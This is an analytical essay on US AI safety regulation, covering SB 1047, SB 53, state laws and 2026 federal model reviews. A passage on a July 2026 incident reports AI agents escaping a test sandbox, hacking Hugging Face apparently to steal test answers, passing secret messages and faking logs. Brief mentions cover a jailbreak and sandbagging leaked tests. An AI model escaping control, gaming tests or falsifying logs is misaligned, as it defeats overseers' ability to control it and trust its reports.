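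A harder problem was that a developer also had to take reasonable care about what other people might do to its model. In June, the Assembly committee doubted that this was possible. According to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's guidance suggested that a customer could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. A user can therefore remove a model's safeguards very cheaply, but the developer would have stayed responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations.

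The final text may have reduced this responsibility, possibly by accident. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy includes copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million but leaves out those fine-tuned for less, which were the main worry. A court might not have accepted that reading, because developers still had to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications" of the original. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source companies even after the changes (Stanford Law School, *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*).

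Accelerationists can fairly say that SB 1047 would have limited open-weight release, though it would have fallen far short of ending it. A company could have published any model too weak to help cause a critical harm, however large the model was. But if a model could give a terrorist real help once somebody removed its safeguards, the developer might have been allowed to offer it through a monitored service but not to publish the weights. This restriction would probably not have blocked any releases in 2024. By 2026, however, a Californian company that wanted to publish an open-weight rival to Mythos, as Kimi's developer did, would have had to show that the risk was reasonable.

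### Prison, and the burden on start-ups

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* covers the letter and Wiener's angry response. The claim was false for every version of the bill, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, which excludes an honest mistake about what a model might do.

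Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody can measure, and might fear prosecution if they left one out. To be safe, their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates useless. This was a fair criticism of the July text, but the August amendments resolved it by removing the perjury clause. Lovely's *Lies and deception* argues that the firm's wider campaign against the bill was misleading.

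The firm's argument about start-ups was weaker. It correctly noted in its letter that some AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, but the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model. The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This was a misreading of the bill, which applied that threshold to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models exceeded it only if all their original training was counted.

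The letter was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning before August 15, and that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. American export controls in the 1990s, for example, restricted "supercomputers" that were slower than a modern phone. The $100 million condition would have kept small companies exempt as computers improved, but not a start-up that spent $100 million on one model. Wiener therefore went too far when he wrote that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups".

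SB 1047 would not have imposed direct costs on universities, because no university spends $100 million on a training run. The bill would have harmed academics, as Li worried, only if companies had stopped publishing large models for them to study.

### Companies leaving California

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. According to ThePrint, Meta similarly complained that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment.

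Wiener replied that developers couldn't avoid the law by leaving California, because it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz correctly answered that the bill contained no such condition, and the final text doesn't contain one either. A court would have had to decide whether the law covered a model trained in Texas. If it didn't, companies had a reason to move their training, and if it did, they could have challenged the law as an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade.

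Companies could also have stayed but kept their best models off the Californian market. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. California is a big market to give up, though, and the veto meant that nobody found out which companies would have done so.

OpenAI mainly argued that federal agencies should handle biological and nuclear risks because they have the expertise and the intelligence, and that fifty sets of state rules would slow companies down. Wiener responded that OpenAI's letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected much more to state agencies enforcing the rules than to what the rules required. Anthropic agreed that Congress might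 be the better body to set the rules but doubted that it would act in time. Both companies wanted some regulation, so their disagreement is poor evidence for either side of the argument about stasis.

### Whether safety rules favour incumbents

Fortune (2024) reported critics' fear that the bill would concentrate AI in a few rich companies. The fear rests on a general argument that regulation favors large companies. Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. If lawyers, audits and records cost $5 million a year, that adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. Large companies can also influence the regulator and survive a year of delay that would bankrupt a smaller competitor.

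SB 1047 would have given most small developers an advantage over incumbents, because they would have had no compliance costs while Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to comply. The argument that regulation protects incumbents is stronger for a company growing towards the threshold, since raising its training budget from $90 million to $110 million could have triggered all the duties at once.

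Such a company would also have been at a disadvantage in court. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of others with comparably powerful models, so established companies would have set the standard for newcomers. This would have encouraged everyone to keep up with good practice, but it would also have let the companies with the most safety staff make entry more expensive.

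The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in June that the bill favoured existing large models and anything built on them, and would discourage companies from training new ones. The text before the June amendments exempted modified versions of existing models from most of its rules. The final text instead favoured training new models. A company could spend up to $100 million training its own model without taking on any duties, but fine-tuning a covered model was exempt on cost grounds only up to $10 million.

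One of the August changes may have hurt small companies. Wiener removed the uniform pricing rule, which would have stopped a developer from offering a favoured customer better terms than a start-up. Both start-ups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences.

The large companies' behaviour does not fit well with the theory that they wrote SB 1047 to shut out competitors. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Google raised concerns. Anthropic fits the theory better, since it already had a safety policy and would have gained from a law that made its rivals adopt one, but it spent the summer asking Wiener to narrow the bill. The bill would have given incumbents a real advantage, but mostly over companies close to the threshold.

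### Regulating models instead of uses

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng made a more fundamental objection in Time, arguing that it is a mistake to regulate a general-purpose technology when the danger lies in particular applications. The same model can help a doctor, run a chatbot or produce political deepfakes, and its developer can't control which. Earlier, in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he had attacked the bill's definition of "hazardous capability" because it could make developers liable for what other people did with their models. The June amendments removed that term, but the final bill still regulated models, as Ng had said.

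Andreessen Horowitz added that making biological weapons and attacking computer networks are already crimes. On this view, the law should punish people who do these things and leave toolmakers alone.

This argument is convincing for most harms. A regulator of medical devices knows more about a faulty diagnostic program than any AI agency would, and the hospital using it can be sued. The argument is much weaker for mass-casualty weapons. Another law won't deter terrorists who expect to kill thousands of people, and no regulator will inspect the place where they prepare the attack. The developer may be the only law-abiding party with a chance to prevent it. Developers also have more control than Ng acknowledged, at least over models they run themselves, as Anthropic's classifiers showed.

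The argument about uses also assumes that a person is using the model to cause the harm. The bill's third category of critical harm covered disasters caused by a model acting largely on its own, where there may be nobody besides the developer to hold responsible.

Some opponents thought any such law was premature. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill. Members of Congress had also argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. A later article in The Nation (2024) answered that the purpose of the bill was to prevent the first such disaster. Anthropic had predicted serious potential for misuse within one to three years. Nine months after that prediction, the company said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological weapons threshold,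 and after twenty months it withheld Mythos. Legislators who waited in 2024 would soon have had evidence that a model might be dangerous, though not evidence of mass casualties.

Supporters' best argument was that voluntary promises don't last. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill, and Wiener argued that companies' commitments might change under "new competitive pressures". This happened in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back dangerous models whatever its competitors did. SB 1047 would have let Anthropic revise its own protocol, but the company would still have had a legal duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

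### Newsom's veto and the case for compute thresholds

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models according to their size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He did not claim that the bill threatened progress as such. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought it might well have to act without Congress.

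Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out small models, whereas accelerationists had complained that it covered too much. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate small models too, which would cover the start-ups and universities that Andreessen Horowitz and Li wanted to protect. The blog thezvi, which supported the bill, told readers to reread Newsom's sentence about small models. Newsom also shared the critics' concern for innovation in the same message, so he was making both complaints.

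His criticism of size as a measure is partly right. A model trained only on genetic data might be dangerous even with very little compute. More efficient training also lets general models fall below a threshold. If developers need only a third of the compute after one year, a model that once took 10^26 operations and cost $139 million to train would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and cost about $46 million. The bill would have covered the first company to build a model with a dangerous ability, but not a company that matched it a year later.

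The annual revision was meant to solve this problem but could have solved only half of it. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25, but the law would still not have covered the $46 million model, because it cost less than $100 million. The Assembly committee had noticed the problem in June and concluded that the legislature might have to lower the $100 million figure itself. That cost condition reassured start-ups, but it would also have made the law miss cheap, dangerous models.

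Thresholds can also become too strict. The committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless, and that testing them might make no sense once much larger models existed. The European Union had chosen a threshold of 10^25, ten times lower. Both figures were estimates, because nobody had measured where danger begins.

A compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test. SB 1047 used one to require security from the first day of training, since a thief can steal a model before its release. A law based only on dangerous abilities would have to make every developer test for them, including a start-up with a $3 million model, because nobody would otherwise know which models had them.

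The bill used both computation counts and evaluations of a system's "actual risks", which Newsom presented as alternatives. Compute and cost determined who had to run tests. The remaining risk then determined whether a company could release its model, so a huge model with no dangerous abilities could have gone on sale. Its developer would have had to write one protocol and pay for one audit a year, whether customers used the model for basic or advanced functions.

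Governor Newsom's proposal to focus on high-risk settings would have worked for hospitals and power stations, where people deliberately install AI systems. It would have done little about a stolen model or a person at home asking for help making a virus, which were the cases the bill was written for.

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2024) called the industry's objections "not frivolous" but urged Newsom to sign anyway, since a veto would suggest that no AI regulation was acceptable before a disaster. That turned out to be too pessimistic, because the next year Wiener brought back the safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections in a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it.

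## The state laws passed after SB 1047

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a better way of regulating frontier models. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach called "trust, but verify", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Under this approach, AI companies design their own precautions, because they know most about their models, but must disclose their evidence so that officials can check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, so a first law should mainly produce evidence for later ones.

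In July, Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He then narrowed it to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the provisions he removed, including independent audits from 2030 and the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. He also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

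### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

- **Safety framework.** A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any important change.
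- **Transparency reports.** When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and their results. Smaller developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.
- **Internal use.** Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use themselves, normally every three months.
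- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.
- **Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

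Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. This gives its promises legal force, but also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will consider pausing" instead of "we will pause" faces little risk of a penalty.

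### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | The same |
| Financial threshold | More than $100 million of computing for one model | More than $500 million of annual revenue, for most duties |
| Safety plan | Published, with required precautions | Published, but the developer chooses the precautions |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No limit on release |
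| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Whistleblowers | Employees in general | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify very large customers | No rule |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, or 30% for a later violation, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
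| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The main objections to SB 1047 don't apply to SB 53. Under SB 53, a company can publish the weights of any model, and a firm that adapts someone else's model isn't a frontier developer unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that spends $139 million on a training run but has little revenue must publish basic facts and report serious incidents. SB 53 has no expiry date, but it contains no ban that would need to be lifted.

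Some critics thought Wiener had conceded too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that he weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who could qualify for those protections. "Illusion" is a slight overstatement, because an older state law still protects any employee who reports a violation. But SB 53 adds no protection for an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal.

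### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, before SB 53. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the original text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut both maximum penalties by 90%. They also defined large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking SB 53.

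New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office is more relevant to concerns about a regulatory ratchet, because officials could add requirements without another vote. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law's definitions.

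Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses much the same template but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in any state. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Like the RAISE Act, SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's law could have had any direct effect before then. The Illinois audits begin a year later.

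### Testing the predictions of 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that AI companies and engineers would leave California. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta still had their headquarters there. They also kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The delays companies announced came from their own safeguards and a security incident, while SB 53 required only a report with each release.

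The companies don't appear to have published their compliance costs. These are probably low, because the leading developers already had safety frameworks and can put the required disclosures in the technical documents they publish with their models anyway.

Nobody can isolate SB 53's effect on the pace of AI or on investment. The law covers all the leading American developers, which leaves no similar group to compare them with. In the same year, models improved rapidly, companies rewrote their own policies, and the federal government began intervening in releases. Investment figures are even harder to interpret, since a Californian company may build its data centres in Texas. A slowdown of a few percent would therefore have gone undetected, though a large exodus would have been visible.

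SB 53 is too weak to test most of what opponents said about SB 1047. It lets companies release any model, so it can't show what would have happened under a law that forbade some releases. It also can't show whether liability for other people's modifications would have discouraged open-weight models. But it is fair evidence against the broader claim that California couldn't pass any law on catastrophic AI risk without driving the industry away.

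SB 53 also didn't make companies keep their promises. It was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back dangerous models. The law required Anthropic to publish the new framework and justify the change, but didn't prevent the change.

### The hack that SB 53 missed

The first serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without supervision. Hundreds of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to KQED.

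At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026). Nobody was killed or injured, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident did not apply. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't deliberately testing for this. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the hack arguably qualified. The Institute for Law & AI considered all three state laws and found it "far from clear" whether the hack qualified.

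This is a serious failure for a law meant mainly to produce evidence. Officials learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The public will learn a little more starting in 2027, when the state must begin publishing anonymized summaries of incident reports.

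Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack met that condition. The bill's yearly audits might also have revealed the weak test environment. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

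OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) asked whether tougher rules would act as a "regulatory moat" against competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI could pay for new safeguards more easily than most companies. But as long as the stricter duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, they would mostly burden OpenAI's large rivals.

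### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the hack in August, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued the company in November. He accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

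The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. This partly supports the argument some people made in 2024 that existing law could deal with AI companies. SB 53 may still matter, because unfair-competition law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes.

But older laws can also support much broader demands. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same general statute as Bonta's case, and the groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The most sweeping restriction anyone had asked a Californian court to impose on the industry therefore didn't depend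 on an AI safety law. Vetoing SB 1047 didn't prevent the request, and repealing SB 53 wouldn't either. A detailed statute might even give companies some protection if it told judges which precautions were enough. SB 53 doesn't, because it leaves all other legal duties in place.

### Fifty sets of rules

Many companies and federal officials object less to any one state law than to the prospect of fifty different ones. Even if each law were narrow, a developer would have to follow all of them, and it can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest rule on training would apply nationally.

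How much state laws slow the industry depends on whether they require approval before a model is released. If a company needed approval from all fifty states, and each had an independent 95% chance of deciding on time, the chance that all fifty would do so would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. Under disclosure laws, a company doesn't have to wait for approval. It can write one framework that satisfies every state and report every incident by the shortest deadline, though it still pays for extra lawyers and paperwork.

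So far the states have mostly copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a "core regulatory template", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" in the same laws. The laws do differ, but a company can satisfy all three by meeting New York's deadline and hiring the auditor Illinois requires.

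The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. Congress rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Later that year, some members tried to put a similar provision in the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, and Congress left it out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that instead used federal lawsuits against states and cuts to their broadband funding. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order doesn't itself cancel any state law, because that would take further action by agencies or courts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly after the order.

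The dispute continued through 2026, and in September the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Newsom had cited this absence to justify SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement. Under the law, California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. New York's new office has a similar power.

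One response to the fear of fifty different state rules is for Congress to set a minimum standard that states may exceed. This would protect people in states that have passed nothing and keep a weak federal law from overriding stronger state ones. But it wouldn't solve the industry's problem, since each state could exceed the minimum in a different way. The Clean Air Act's compromise for cars lets California set stricter emission standards with federal approval. Other states may copy those standards but not write their own, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules.

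Accelerationists would object to even two sets of rules if California's were strict enough. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), California legislators introduced several bills on December 7, 2026 that go much further than SB 53, including one for an outright moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors at the companies. None of these bills had become law, and legislators introduced them after a real attack, so they may be a response to the kind of evidence that SB 53 was supposed to encourage. But if the moratorium passed, California could stop much of the country's frontier development by itself. A federal minimum alone would not prevent this, but adding a federal maximum would.

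## US government testing and blocking of models in 2026

In 2026 the executive branch began influencing which frontier models companies could release, and when, without new legislation from Congress. President Trump had returned to office promising less AI regulation. By July his administration had made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a launch. California's officials could not have done either under SB 53.

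### The June executive order

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, White House officials disagreed about how much control they should have over such models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested licensing them much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and other officials objected. The White House then drafted a voluntary scheme, invited the heads of the big AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, and canceled it about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would lead to licensing, slow American AI and give China the lead.

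Trump signed a very similar order on June 2. The main change was that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. Much of the order is defensive acceleration, including a clearinghouse that helps companies find and patch software vulnerabilities. The part about new models, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), works like this:

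1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

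The order does not authorize any mandatory licence or permit. But it sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the trusted partners before everyone else gets it, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

The administration presents the scheme as a partnership. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts it with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and denies that the administration picks winners and losers. The stated goal is to get the best and safest technology into use quickly. On paper, "partnership" is a fair description because developers can decline to take part, but a critic quoted in the LessWrong post thought the order was preparing the machinery for licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* called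 the same machinery, above all a government test for dangerous ability, a good foundation for mandatory rules and criticized Trump for stopping short of them.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day.

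Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which, it said, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders can't compare its description with the government's evidence.

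The legal basis was also unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the export regulations as poorly suited to withdrawing a model. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump officials had rescinded in May 2025.

Customers got the models back on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but instead gave it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI cooperated but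 said such a process should not "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. But on August 3, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them first, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

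The two sides agreed that month on which documents to produce, but the government then withheld them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of the records, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework.

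The government cited national security and the confidentiality of the customer lists it had drawn the partners from as its reasons for secrecy. Both reasons have some merit. If the hacking tests leaked, for instance, a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But neither reason explains why a company can't learn in advance whether its model is likely to be covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing a rule, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

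### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question could affect safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

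In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, Conner argued that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Officials were deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early, and when the public could have it. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order, and considered the prediction confirmed by June 26 (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

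The licensing label describes the practice better than the law. Under a true licensing system, a company that sells without approval breaks the law, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have broken the law by ignoring the government's request. As Just Security points out, the administration couldn't have required permits without statutory authority, and the order didn't invoke any. But OpenAI had just seen its closest competitor lose two models, so it had good reason to comply anyway. It may also have wanted to sell to the government, and a Lawfare article observes that "voluntary" looks different to a company that has the government as a customer.

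Sacks's reported fear largely came true within weeks. Accelerationists can fairly count this as evidence for the ratchet argument. But an administration that opposed AI regulation did this with powers it already had, not by stretching a licensing law that safety advocates had won. Defeating every AI safety bill in the country would not have removed those powers.

### The White House Accord

In late September the administration returned to self-regulation. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

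- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Its outside audits go further than SB 53, but a company that skipped them would face no penalty under the accord. The accord also doesn't restrain the government, since it doesn't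 specify when officials will ask companies to delay a release or make them withdraw a model.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei had asked for a mandatory system in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he accepts the old objection that regulators often know too little to make good decisions, and says this is why Anthropic first supported disclosure laws such as SB 53. He thought binding rules were justified once Mythos had shown how well a model could hack.

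Amodei bases his proposal on the FAA. An independent tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The law would have to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though Amodei's essay doesn't specify how.

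| Question | The June 12 directive | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | Use of two models by foreign nationals | Release of models with unacceptable risks |
| Whom does it cover? | Anthropic and, in effect, all users of the two models | Developers of models above a compute threshold |
| What triggers it? | A security concern that the letter didn't specify | A finding about one of four named risks |
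| How does it end? | The government restores access | Presumably, the developer reduces the risk and has the model tested again |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Department | The government, using an independent tester's findings |
| What does enforcement cost everyone else? | Sudden loss of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use | Later releases, and the cost of testing |

In the same essay, Amodei asks for faster approval of new medicines. He writes that for technologies that AI will accelerate, "in contrast to AI itself", he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing important risks. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work. He expects AI to produce many more candidates, and better ones. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they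 would need before accepting computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, or existing patient data in place of some placebo patients.

Amodei wants tighter rules for a few AI models and looser ones for medicine, and he suggests energy and materials science may need similar reforms. Someone who wanted technological stasis would not ask for looser rules in these fields. An accelerationist can still reply that delaying a frontier model also delays the drugs it would help discover. But if testing really takes only a month, that delay is small compared with seven years of drug approval.

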